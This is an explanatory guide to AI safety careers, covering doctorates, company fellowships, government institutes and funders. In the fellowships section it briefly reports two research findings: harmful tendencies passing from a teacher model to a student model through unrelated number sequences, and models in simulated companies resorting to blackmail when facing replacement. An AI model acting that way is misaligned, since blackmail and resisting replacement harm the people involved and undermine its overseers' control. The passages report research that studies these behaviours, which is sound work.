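Someone who finishes a fellowship without a job offer can apply for a doctorate instead. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, a post from late 2024, describes repeatedly meeting people who had just completed MATS or a similar programme and had no firm plans. Some went on to do independent research, which the post describes as often worse than doing a doctorate. But universities recruit slowly, and a successful applicant waits almost a year to start.

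A doctorate takes three to seven years, depending on the country. People in AI safety disagree about whether a newcomer should spend that long on one.

### Finding a supervisor and a post

A doctoral student mostly does research, under a professor who may have little interest in AI safety. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Gleave, Ortega and McGowan suggest finding out how good the supervisor is as a researcher and as a mentor, how much they care about safety, and how freely their students choose projects. The supervisor's current students are the best people to ask. Adam Gleave, whose opinions the essay mainly presents, has a doctorate from Berkeley and founded the alignment non-profit FAR.AI. Even he would probably choose an engineering job at a top safety non-profit over a doctorate in a low-ranked department where nobody works on safety.

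Some professors recruit specifically for safety. Guy Zyskind's University of Miami advertisement, *Funded PhDs in multi-agent AI safety, security, and privacy* (2026), offers places starting in spring or autumn 2027. Other supervisors include David Krueger in Montreal and the professors at CHAI in Berkeley. Universities also teach the subject to students who haven't committed to it. Boaz Barak's Harvard course, *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2026), covers topics from interpretability to biosecurity. Students had to complete an assignment in August to be considered for a place.

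After the doctorate, many academics take a postdoc, a temporary research job in which they publish more and develop their own agenda. The next step is a faculty post. A professor can supervise several doctoral students at once, so each new professor who works on safety eases the shortage of supervisors a little.

Growth in AI hiring doesn't necessarily create safety posts. *Harvard Science Division Launches Five AI-Related Faculty Searches* (Gerstein and Mahajan, 2026) describes posts for people who will apply AI to subjects such as statistics and the life sciences. A safety researcher may have to compete for a general post, such as those in UBC's *Assistant Professor Research (up to 2 positions)* (2026), which pay $180,000 to $230,000, presumably in Canadian dollars.

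### Learning to choose a problem

Gleave argues for a doctorate because it trains research leads, people who come up with research ideas, pick the best ones and decide what to do with the results. Research leads resemble the connectors in MATS's report on talent needs. Testing an idea might take six months, but an experienced supervisor can often tell straight away that it won't work. A student who brings one idea a week gets about 26 judgements in the time it would take to test a single idea. The student gradually learns to predict these judgements, and eventually has good reasons to disagree with some of them.

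Gleave and colleagues think the alternatives usually teach this less well. Junior staff at companies and non-profits mostly carry out other people's ideas. Independent researchers choose their own, but few find a mentor who can spare an hour every other week, which Gleave and colleagues consider the minimum for most people. MATS fellows get more mentoring than that, but only for a few months. Doctoral students have funding for long enough to try two or more ambitious agendas, although many waste the opportunity on safe, incremental work.

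*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by someone who quit a safety doctorate in Germany, describes a much worse way to learn. Students may see their supervisor once a week at most, the supervisor may not know their topic well, and it can take months to find out whether anything worked. Some cannot choose their project because the professor hired them to do the work for a particular grant. Both essays describe the mentor as very important, so they disagree mainly about how likely a student is to find a good one.

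A good supervisor may still know nothing about safety. Gleave concedes that a doctorate teaches people to predict whether a project will work, but not much about judging whether the result would matter. Company staff hear about urgent problems directly, while academics, according to the former student, often invent a problem and convince themselves it's important. Students can partly make up for this by attending safety workshops or doing an internship.

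A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* objected that many doctorates teach bad methods and obscure writing, and sometimes reward fraud. Someone replied that this is true of some research groups, but argued that even a mediocre doctorate drills in basic habits, such as comparing a method with a simple alternative, repeating the experiment and reporting how uncertain the result is. The person replying often found these steps missing from work by safety researchers who had neither a doctorate nor a close mentor.

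### When five years is too long

Gleave estimates that becoming a research lead takes about five years. If transformative AI (AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution) were certain to arrive in exactly ten years, someone starting now would have five years left to contribute as a research lead. One commenter pointed out that people often confuse this with its arriving *within* ten years, which could mean next year. Another replied that a doctorate could still be worthwhile if it made someone's research, say, three times as good.

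A simple model can be used to work out when a doctorate is worth the delay. Suppose the chance of transformative AI arriving is the same every year, with a 50% chance that it arrives within *h* years. Assume also that doctoral students produce nothing useful while they study, and that research is worthless once the AI arrives. Someone who starts work after *D* years of study can then expect 2^(−*D*/*h*) times as many useful years as someone who starts now. The doctorate is therefore worth the delay only if it makes each later year of research more than 2^(*D*/*h*) times as valuable as it would have been without the doctorate.

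For a five-year doctorate, the required improvement is:

| Years until a 50% chance of arrival | Required improvement |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 times |
| 5 | 2 times |
| 2 | 5.7 times |

A threefold improvement is enough if *h* is more than about 3.2 years. But someone who takes a job also improves over five years, so the doctorate would have to make them three times as good as the job would have, which is a lot to expect. However, the model understates the value of a doctorate by assuming that students produce nothing. One commenter gave Stephen Casper as an example of someone who did safety research throughout a doctorate. For a student like that, the delay may matter very little.

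### Compute and unreleased models

Transformer reports that training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Gleave told the magazine that academic computer science "is not structured to support that". According to *Compute Cluster*, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, has made 256 chips available to safety researchers for free. That is about 400 times fewer than a leading model needs.

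Most safety experiments don't involve training a leading model. Universities can afford to run existing models or train them a little further, and interpretability, red-teaming and theory can all be done on smaller budgets. But an academic who shows that a method works on a small model then has to persuade someone with a bigger budget to try it on a large one. In the discussion below *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, someone with experience of academic research called compute a "medium-sized deal", and said they had often dropped ideas without trying them because they assumed the work would need too much compute.

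Extra compute wouldn't give academics access to models that companies haven't released. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the best models, and that without access "it feels like the work you're doing is less relevant". Access also varies within companies, and some employees say they have little more than academics do. Academics have worse access but more freedom over what they study.

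### Papers and credentials

Conferences take at least three months to review a paper. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, considers this far too slow for work on leading models, but it is a weak objection to a doctorate because students can post a paper online before submitting it for review. Gleave told Transformer that people have usually seen the big machine learning papers before the conference.

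The quality of reviewing is a more serious problem. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and some have ChatGPT do the reviewing. The former student in Germany compared the process to a random number generator. Still, learning to write for reviewers helps people reach researchers outside AI safety. Krueger wrote in 2023 that one reason safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing at conferences was that they didn't know how to write a machine learning paper. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore mainstream conferences and reinvent existing methods.

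Academic interest in safety also affects what students can study. Naomi Saphra, then an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that safety was a "super, super hot topic" and that academia was "not hurting for students". In a 2024 paper, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked that interpretability attracted people because students needed advisers, funders needed people to fund, and there was free pizza. A doctorate gives students more freedom than most jobs, but they still need a supervisor for their topic, and supervisors also follow fashions and funding.

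Most safety jobs do not require a doctorate. The former student notes that the heads of interpretability at Google and Anthropic had no graduate degrees, while Gleave observes that most research leads at companies seem to have doctorates. Both can be true, and neither shows how much the degree helped. A doctorate is more clearly useful in governance, where it adds credibility.

One argument for a doctorate is that it can add a researcher to the field even when the number of safety jobs is fixed. A safety organisation that rejects one applicant will probably hire another who also cares about safety, whereas a university department might otherwise give the place to someone who would have worked on something else.

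### Pay and grants

According to Transformer, the average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Gleave says the stipend feels like a raise to someone straight out of a first degree and a painful cut to someone leaving industry. Both essays also warn that many doctoral students are unhappy, though Gleave thinks much of the strain comes from open-ended research itself and suspects that independent researchers may fare as badly. The former student recommends setting a date in advance to reconsider the doctorate, because people find it hard to quit.

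The Future of Life Institute's *Fellowships* supported doctoral students and postdocs from 2021, with separate schemes for technical research and US-China AI governance. The institute took no applications in autumn 2026 while it reassessed the programme, and has given no date for a decision.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* is open until 20 December 2026 but no longer pays tuition or living costs. Fellows get $7,000 a year for compute and conferences, $600 for wellbeing and productivity, and small grants for equipment. By comparison, a MATS technical fellow can spend more than $14,000 on compute in one month. The fellowship supports research on how AI systems with different goals can cooperate, and the foundation generally won't fund work on aligning one AI system with one person. Students in any country can apply, and can renew the award each year if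 their research stays on this topic.

Most doctoral students need a stipend from their university or their supervisor's grants. This can limit their freedom, because a student on a grant may have to work on whatever it covers. A student with their own money can choose a supervisor who has no funding for safety. Public research councils, such as Germany's DFG and the Dutch NWO, fund many subjects, and safety researchers can apply for their competitive grants. In the United States, the publication Transformer found that federal agencies had little interest in alignment research. The UK's AI Security Institute also makes grants.

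### An invitation to mathematicians

Some academics try to bring colleagues with doctorates in other subjects into AI safety. In *Math for AI Safety* (2026), Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, invites mathematicians to work on AI systems that people can understand and steer, and that cooperate with people and each other. Levine arranges the invitation by field, so that a logician or a geometer can turn straight to familiar material, and gives at least one open problem in each field that requires no background in AI safety.

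The problem for logicians is a version of the prisoner's dilemma played by computer programs that can read each other's code. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots seem to be stuck, because each needs a proof that the other will cooperate before it can cooperate itself.

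They do cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. The theorem concerns formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. If the system can prove "if statement S is provable, then S is true", then it can prove S itself. The argument has three steps:

1. Let S be "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If a proof of S exists, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes S true. The system can verify this by examining the two programs.
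3. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove S. Both FairBots find a proof and cooperate.

This version of FairBot can search through proofs of any length, which no real computer could do. The open problem is to work out how long the proofs must be before two limited FairBots cooperate. Levine suggests starting with a small experiment that raises the limit on proof length until the two FairBots cooperate.

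For training, Levine recommends ARENA, MATS, SPAR and the Iliad Intensive, a month-long theory course. Mathematicians who accept the invitation may bring new methods, but many would learn about safety from the same programmes as everyone else.

Other academics have received similar invitations. CAIS's *Field Building* lists a seven-month fellowship for philosophers among its past projects. Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, supported the fellowship with a $1,433,000 grant that also covered a workshop and competition prizes. In November 2026, Anthropic invited professors in quantitative subjects to apply for paid placements of up to six months, which did not require a machine learning background.

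Levine's open problems also show how much of this work AI can now do. One of Anthropic's models produced about 200 pages of candidate problems overnight, and an OpenAI model checked them for Levine. While checking the FairBot problem, the OpenAI model found a gap in a published proof, which the proof's author then corrected. A newcomer who solves one of these problems with similar help may struggle to show how much of the solution was their own.

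### Judging people when AI writes papers

Hiring committees in theoretical computer science already have trouble judging candidates by their publications. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, argues that AI makes it easier to prove theorems and write papers, so committees can learn less about a candidate from a long publication list. Papers in the field list authors alphabetically, which already hid who did what. Authors can disclose how they used AI, but Fortnow expects them to word these statements carefully once jobs depend on them. Recommendation letters may not help much either, because AI seems to write many of them.

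Fortnow endorses a proposal from a group of theory professors that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, plus any number of earlier ones, and test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them. A candidate might have to explain a proof at a blackboard, for example. Huiberts reports in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that many European committees already ask for three papers, though far from all do. In mathematics, the doctoral student Harlev asks committees, in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (2026), to state in this year's advertisements which skills they expect to remain valuable.

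STOC, a leading theory conference, has also changed its rules for 2027. Each author may appear on at most five submissions, and every paper needs a 20-to-30-minute video of an author explaining it. *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog Fortnow shares with Bill Gasarch, warns that the limit could hurt students whose supervisor writes many papers, since the supervisor may run out of submissions before reaching theirs. The videos could also disadvantage non-native English speakers.

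These changes most directly affect AI safety researchers who do mathematical work, since they may apply to the same departments. Computational Complexity's *Fall Jobs Post 2026* (2026) predicts that rich universities and the main state universities will keep hiring theorists while many others cut back. The strongest candidates should still find good posts, but it may be easier to get a job at a top university than at a middling one.

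## Jobs and fellowships at AI companies and government institutes

AI companies have unreleased models that academics lack, and they pay far more than universities. They recruit safety researchers through job adverts, student placements and, increasingly, fellowships. A fellowship lets a company work with someone for several months before deciding whether to hire them, which helps because employers find it hard to judge newcomers from an application.

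### Applying for a job

Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team hires directly. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, ask applicants for a CV and a short note on why they would suit the team and why they want to join. The team invites some applicants to a brief interview, for which practice doesn't help much. A fairly small number then have about four longer interviews, and very few reach the last round, which matches them with a team. The process usually takes at least a couple of months.

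Candidates can use AI agents in every engineering interview, and Farquhar and Shah expect most who choose not to use them to fail. They also want people who believe that AGI may come soon and could threaten humanity's survival. Applicants whose previous jobs don't show this concern need to explain why they want to change direction.

These jobs rarely suit beginners. Google DeepMind's London advert, *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), asks for a relevant degree or equivalent experience, plus three years in software development or machine learning. In the United States, the same job pays $174,000 to $253,000 a year plus equity.

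Google DeepMind doesn't seem to run a safety fellowship. Google and DeepMind place students on general AI research teams for several months, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research*, but only some of these placements involve safety. DeepMind's safety team encourages its staff to advise outside researchers, as Neel Nanda does at MATS. Farquhar and Shah say many of the people they advised now work full-time on safety, some at Google DeepMind and many at Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute.

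### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic's fellowship is the largest of the company schemes described here. It began as a pilot in which Anthropic planned to take 10 to 15 people for six months. Fellows now stay for four months, and more than 200 have taken part since early 2025.

Anthropic's researchers pitch project ideas to fellows, who choose one and shape it with their mentor. The projects are experimental, follow the company's research priorities and should end in something public, such as a paper. Fellows mostly use open-source models and public APIs (interfaces that let any customer use a company's models), according to Anthropic's job advert for cohorts from July 2026. They work remotely or in shared offices in Berkeley and London, which their mentors visit. Constellation, a research centre that also runs the Astra fellowship, manages the applications and the Berkeley office.

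Anthropic's fellows receive $3,850 a week, more than twice the MATS stipend, although MATS also provides housing. This would be about $200,000 over a full year, well within the range that Google DeepMind offers an engineer with three years' experience. Each fellow also gets about $15,000 a month for compute. Unlike MATS, Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows, so applicants need the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada.

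In one of the better-known projects, fellows studied what they called subliminal learning. They had a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on those numbers. The student developed the same preference, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way, even after careful filtering, but only if teacher and student had started as the same base model.

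Another project put 16 leading models in simulated companies where they could send emails and read sensitive information. When they faced replacement or a conflict with their goals, models from several developers resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail.

### Who gets in, and who gets hired

The usual figure for the programme's acceptance rate is 1.6%. The best source is a Virginia Tech news item about a successful applicant, *ECE Ph.D. student awarded prestigious Anthropic Fellowship* (2025), which reports that Anthropic accepted 32 of 2,000 applicants for the second cohort. The rate may have changed a lot since then. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a rate for later cohorts, which account for about three-quarters of all fellows if the pilot took as many as planned.

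Anthropic says applicants for its fellowship don't need a doctorate, machine learning experience or any publications. But *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* suggests, from anecdotal evidence, that the median person on a full-time safety fellowship has a first-author paper at a top machine learning conference or the equivalent. With more than 60 applicants for each place, meeting the minimum requirements is unlikely to be enough.

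Over 65% of fellows have published work from their fellowship. An older figure of 80% still circulates, but the University of Chicago's listing for the programme attributes it to a single early cohort. The most recent fellows have had little time to publish, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that fellows have become less productive.

More than 35% of fellows from past cohorts later worked full-time on safety at Anthropic. According to the advert for the July cohorts, over 40% received an offer, and *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) gives a range of 25 to 50% for previous cohorts. These figures are compatible because some people turn offers down. If 35% holds for all 200 fellows, the programme has supplied Anthropic with about 70 safety staff whose work the company had already observed for months. Many of them already had strong records and might have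 found safety jobs without the programme.

Anthropic's fellowship programme no longer covers only safety. USC Viterbi (2026) lists five tracks: AI safety, AI security, machine learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. The advert for the safety track says the programme aims to accelerate safety research and foster research talent, while the University of Chicago's listing refers to "AI research and engineering talent". A former Anthropic fellow may therefore have spent four months on ordinary AI development.

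### Placements for experienced people

The Anthropic Residency is for professors, technical founders and senior engineers who want to move into AI safety. Anthropic pays them at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, roughly two to two-and-a-half times what a fellow gets. Its researchers outline the problems, and each resident has a mentor, time for private study and access to the most capable AI models. Anthropic wants people who can already set a research agenda and judge what is worth doing, because it thinks these skills matter more as models improve.

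Philosophers, economists, lawyers and cognitive scientists can apply for a different four-month fellowship. According to Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, they will use frontier models and internal tools to test and improve Claude, Anthropic's AI model, on hard questions in their subjects. They will also design reinforcement learning environments, which are tasks a model can train on. Helping Claude reason about ethics, for example, may make it safer, but it also makes it a better product.

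### OpenAI's fellowship

OpenAI is running its first Safety Fellowship from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. OpenAI (2026) describes it as a pilot for outside researchers, who receive a monthly stipend, compute and help from OpenAI mentors. They can work remotely or alongside other fellows at Constellation in Berkeley. They should produce substantial work by the end, such as a paper, a dataset or a benchmark (a standard test for models).

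Fellows get API credits but no access to OpenAI's internal systems, so they can study how released models behave but can't inspect unreleased ones or find out exactly how OpenAI trained its models. The programme's broad list of topics includes ethics, privacy and the oversight of AI agents. OpenAI welcomed applicants from social science and human-computer interaction. Unlike Anthropic's advert, OpenAI's announcement doesn't present the fellowship as a possible route to a job at the company.

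The table compares these schemes with staff jobs at Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute.

| Position | Length | Pay | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic fellow | 4 months | $3,850 a week | Mostly public models |
| Anthropic resident | 6 weeks to 6 months | $350,000–500,000 a year | Frontier models |
| Anthropic conceptual reasoning fellow | 4 months | $100,000–167,000 in total | Frontier models and internal tools |
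| OpenAI safety fellow | Nearly 5 months | Monthly stipend | API credits |
| Google DeepMind safety engineer (US) | Staff job | $174,000–253,000 a year, plus equity | Frontier models |
| AI Security Institute research scientist | Staff job | £85,000–135,000 a year | Works with developers |

### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute pays less than the companies but more than most public bodies. The salaries in the table come from the institute's *Research Scientist, AISI*. A trainee on Anthropic's fellowship in London gets £2,310 a week, or about £120,000 over a full year, which is more than a scientist at the bottom of the institute's pay scale earns.

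The AI Security Institute competes on influence instead. *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, an advert for its model transparency team, promises "direct lines" to the Prime Minister's office and work with the companies that build the leading models. Someone who wants to study those models without working for their developers might reasonably prefer the institute.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also hires people from fellowships. Constellation says more than 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. It names both government institutes among their employers but doesn't say how many people went to each. Staff from the two institutes advise residents at MATS, according to cleverhack, so newcomers can get to know them before applying.

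### The argument for joining a company

Many people in AI safety believe they can do the most good inside an AI company. The argument depends on five premises:

1. Some important research needs unreleased models, details of how they were trained, or more compute than outsiders can get.
2. The new employee will have this access and enough freedom to use it.
3. The company will act on what they find.
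4. They will achieve more than the person the company would otherwise have hired, and the difference will be larger than what they could have added elsewhere.
5. Their work will reduce the risk from AI more than it helps the company build dangerous systems.

Farquhar and Shah argue that access matters because their team can do research that would be hard to do anywhere except at a leading AI company. But they also say that many of their ideas don't benefit from being pursued inside one and can be done better outside. The subliminal learning project came from a programme whose fellows mostly use public tools. Access matters most for questions such as which stage of training caused an unwanted behaviour, and less for questions about how a finished model behaves.

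Access also varies within companies, so anyone joining for this reason needs to know what their particular team can use.

There is some evidence that companies act on safety research. One Anthropic fellow developed a way to block a whole class of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) after seeing only a few examples. Anthropic made this a key part of its ASL-3 safeguards, the protections it adds to models that could help people build weapons. Farquhar and Shah say that Google's leaders support their team, and that Google's reputation for responsibility makes its actions more influential with policymakers. They were recruiting at the time, so they had a reason to present the team's influence favourably. Campus Technology points out that fellows usually have no direct authority over product releases.

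How much difference someone makes by taking a job depends on who would take it otherwise. Suppose someone would do research worth 10 units a year at a company, and the next-best applicant would do research worth 8. By accepting, the first person adds 2 units. If they could instead do research worth 5 units at a small non-profit that would otherwise leave the post empty, they would add all 5. This calculation matters most for jobs with many strong applicants, and it ignores any useful work the rejected applicant might do instead. Farquhar and Shah reply that much of their team's work is neglected, and that perhaps nobody else would have done it.

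Pay is a good personal reason to join a company, but it doesn't make the research more useful. It can also make a job harder to leave if the employee comes to think the company is doing harm.

### Publication review

A company can prevent its researchers from publishing what they find. Transformer reports that companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind tightened their rules on publishing from about 2022, as they began to sell products and compete with each other. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, felt fairly well insulated from commercial pressure there but suspected that staying insulated would be harder now.

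Another former OpenAI employee, who asked to remain anonymous, described the company's review process as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look rather than whether it was correct. This also affected what people chose to study, because they questioned putting so much time into a paper they expected the company to block. A former researcher told Transformer that OpenAI set a much lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its drawbacks.

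These accounts come from a few people and describe one company. They are still worrying, because outsiders can't count the papers a company blocked, let alone the projects nobody started. The Anthropic fellowship provides some evidence that a company will allow critical research, since its fellows published the blackmail experiment. But that paper reported bad behaviour in models from many companies, which is less damaging to any one of them than a paper about its models alone would be.

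Fellows may face a milder version of the same pressure. Anthropic advertises for fellows who would be interested in a permanent job there, and a fellow's mentor may have a say in who gets one. Fellows might decide that an awkward topic isn't worth the risk, even if nobody asks them to avoid it.

### Does safety work help companies compete?

Safety research, such as work on better defences against jailbreaks, can help a company release a powerful model sooner. If Anthropic would have released a model anyway, a defence developed by one of its fellows reduces the harm the model can do. If Anthropic would otherwise have waited, the defence may bring the release forward and put pressure on competitors to hurry. Outsiders rarely know what the company would have done without the research, so they can rarely judge its effect.

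Safety staff can also improve a company's reputation. Transformer describes "safety-washing", in which company leaders warn that AI could be catastrophic, then point to their own safety research as a reason to trust them to build it first. Researchers can contribute to this without intending to, just by doing good work there.

A fellowship that trains people in reinforcement learning may also add to a company's supply of ordinary AI developers. The case for joining a company is therefore stronger for jobs that give it less commercial help. Testing models for hidden goals, for example, helps less than making them better at following instructions, though it still has some commercial value because customers want models they can trust.

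### What has happened to workers' bargaining power

Even if a company's leaders care little about safety, they may have to listen to employees they can't replace. Belfield (2020) argued in *Activism by the AI Community* that AI workers had won several victories because their skills were scarce and they shared a strong culture. In April 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter opposing Project Maven, the company's contract with the US Department of Defense. Two months later, Google announced that it wouldn't renew the contract and published a set of AI principles.

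Belfield also saw weaknesses. Few technology workers belonged to unions, and non-disclosure agreements limited what people could say, even after they left. Belfield expected universities and online courses to train many more AI workers. If the supply of workers grew faster than demand, each would have less power. A larger community might also be less united, because its members would no longer all know each other from the same small conferences.

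Belfield's forecast about supply concerned AI workers in general, but it fits junior safety researchers well. A company that gets 2,000 applications for 32 places has little reason to fear that one fellow will leave. Demand for top AI researchers, however, has kept up with supply, and Rumage reports that some companies offer them pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A newcomer who joins a company to influence it may therefore wait years to gain much bargaining power, and AI agents could lengthen the wait by doing more of junior researchers' work.

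It's harder to say whether safety researchers have become less united. Kidd and his critic disagreed about how well recent MATS fellows understood the risks, and Google DeepMind's team tries to preserve a common purpose by choosing people who already share it. Individuals can still get attention by resigning, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic. But a widely read resignation doesn't necessarily change what a company does, whereas the Google employees of 2018 got their company to drop a contract.

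### Internal teams and outside auditors

Six US companies have agreed to do more safety monitoring. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed commitments with the White House that *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as voluntary. Officials met the companies in December to set deadlines (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). By 31 December, each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Companies face no penalty for missing the deadlines, according to Faisal.

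The agreement will probably do little for beginners at first. The companies had less than four weeks between the meeting and the deadline, while Google DeepMind's safety team usually needs at least two months to hire someone. They are therefore more likely to move existing staff into the new teams and sign contracts with existing auditors. Those auditors will want people who know how companies train and test their models, and most such people already work at AI companies, government institutes or a few non-profits. Auditing could therefore worsen the shortage of experienced supervisors in the short run.

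If audits become routine, auditors may also need junior staff to run tests and check results. These jobs would let newcomers examine powerful models without working for the companies that make them. But an auditor that depends on a company's fees may hesitate to publish bad news about it.

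## Who pays for newcomers

Outside the AI companies, philanthropists pay for most of the training that newcomers get. MATS, for example, supports its fellows with donated money. Transformer reports that a small, close-knit group of donors with ties to effective altruism funds many of the programmes that train alignment researchers, including MATS and ARENA.

Some funders also give money directly to individuals, for example to support six months of independent research. Others hand part of their budget to a regrantor, a trusted person who can award grants without asking the funder each time. A regrantor may decide within days, while a large grant round can take more than half a year.

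A fellowship is usually the simplest way for a newcomer to get funding, because the programme has already secured the money. Anyone who wants their own grant has to write a budget, explain what the work is for and sometimes find a charity willing to receive the money.

### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from summer 2026, counts about $400 million in public AI safety grants from Coefficient in 2025. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, one of Coefficient's grantmakers expected about $1 billion in 2026.

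Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, reported a much lower figure in late 2025, saying that Coefficient had put more than $205 million towards groups "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024. The bulletin's figure includes a second Coefficient fund, for global catastrophic risks, and Coefficient may have published more of its 2025 grants by the time the bulletin came out. The bulletin's figure leaves out any grants that Coefficient keeps private.

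The bulletin lists 226 Coefficient grants for 2025, so the average was about $1.8 million. Coefficient therefore mostly pays organisations, which then pay people. Its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance projects, which closed in January 2026, was open to individuals, but typical grants were $200,000 to $2 million a year. Coefficient Giving's *Capacity-building grants for AI risk* describes a scheme for projects such as community building and skills training.

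Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research, not applications. Increasingly, its staff decide what kind of organisation is missing, look for a founder and help them start one. They closed an open call for proposals to make time for this. A newcomer with an unusual idea now has one fewer place to send it, although one of the new organisations might later hire them.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

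Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026. In 2025 it recommended $34.33 million in grants, including about $29 million for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

SFF asks a panel of evaluators to estimate how much good each extra dollar would do at each applicant organisation. Tallinn indicates how far to trust each evaluator, and software combines these judgements into a list of grants. Evaluators can revise their estimates after talking to each other, and Tallinn can adjust the result. A round takes six to eight months.

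Applicants can get money sooner through a speculation grant. Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses people who can approve these grants on their own judgement, and most organisations receive the money within a month of approval. An application normally needs a speculation grant to enter the round. SFF says that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one, but the share among all applicants could be lower.

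The panel sometimes disagrees with the person who approved the early money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists a speculation grant of about $434,000 to the Center for AI Safety, but the panel later recommended only $289,000.

SFF funds individuals only if they have a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives the money on their behalf. Most newcomers who benefit from SFF therefore do so through a programme. In 2025 SFF recommended $289,000 for MATS, $200,000 for AI Safety Camp and $1,014,000 for PIBBSS, which runs a fellowship for researchers from other sciences. But $994,000 of the PIBBSS money and $110,000 of the AI Safety Camp money were matching pledges. Tallinn pays these only if the organisation raises money from other donors. SFF uses them partly to make organisations less dependent on it.

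The same round shows how much funding can depend on who evaluates an application. The six main evaluators recommended nothing for AI Safety Camp and $12,000 for PIBBSS. Nearly all the money for both came from three evaluators on a separate track, set up to support uses of AI that strengthen human freedom. The main evaluators may have seen some value in the programmes but left them to colleagues who were keener.

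### Small grants to individuals

From 2017, people without an organisation's backing could apply to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). According to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, it granted about $1.35 million a year in 2019 and 2020, over three rounds of around 50 applications each. By 2026 it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000.

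LTFF is closing. Its head, Caleb Parikh, explains in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that the managers want to do other work and that many more funders support AI safety than in 2017. There were also legal problems, because the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses the fund, took on more risk when it paid individuals, companies or people doing work close to political advocacy. These were among the grants Parikh was most excited about, but Parikh began to consider only grants that the charity could easily handle.

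About $2.8 million of the remaining money will go to existing applicants and similar projects. About $0.9 million more will start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, run by a separate full-time team. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* says the new fund will take open applications from individuals and new organisations and typically make grants below $150,000. It argues that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project happens, and that many large funders don't make grants that small.

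The new fund hasn't said how quickly it will reply, and warns that its first few months will be slow. Delay matters more to a person than to an organisation. The announcement says applicants who can't get money in time may choose something safer, such as a doctorate or a secure job. LTFF's parent organisation had already made applicants wait during a merger. According to *EA Funds grantmaking pause*, it planned not to process requests submitted after 9 May until at least 1 August.

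Manifund is faster. Applicants post their proposals publicly, and regrantors decide independently which to support, sometimes within days. The bulletin reports 234 grants worth about $6 million in 2025, an average of around $26,000. BlueDot Impact began making grants to individuals and new projects in 2026, and planned to increase the total from $400,000 to about $4 million. Because Coefficient funds BlueDot, some of Tuna and Moskovitz's money may pass through two organisations before it reaches a newcomer.

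### Lightcone Commons

In 2026, Oliver Habryka, who was also an LTFF manager, launched *Lightcone Commons*, a platform where funders can share applications and costs. Applicants describe the project, what they would do with the money, who is involved and some practical details. Individuals can apply without a fiscal sponsor, because the platform can provide one if the work counts as charitable. Applicants can live in almost any country, though Habryka has found it nearly impossible to send money to Russia or India.

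Funders who like the same project split its cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one funder has $3 million to give and another has $1 million. The first wants to give a project up to $100,000, and the second wants it to have $150,000. They split the initial $100,000 three to one, so the first funder pays $75,000 and the second pays $25,000. The second funder then pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

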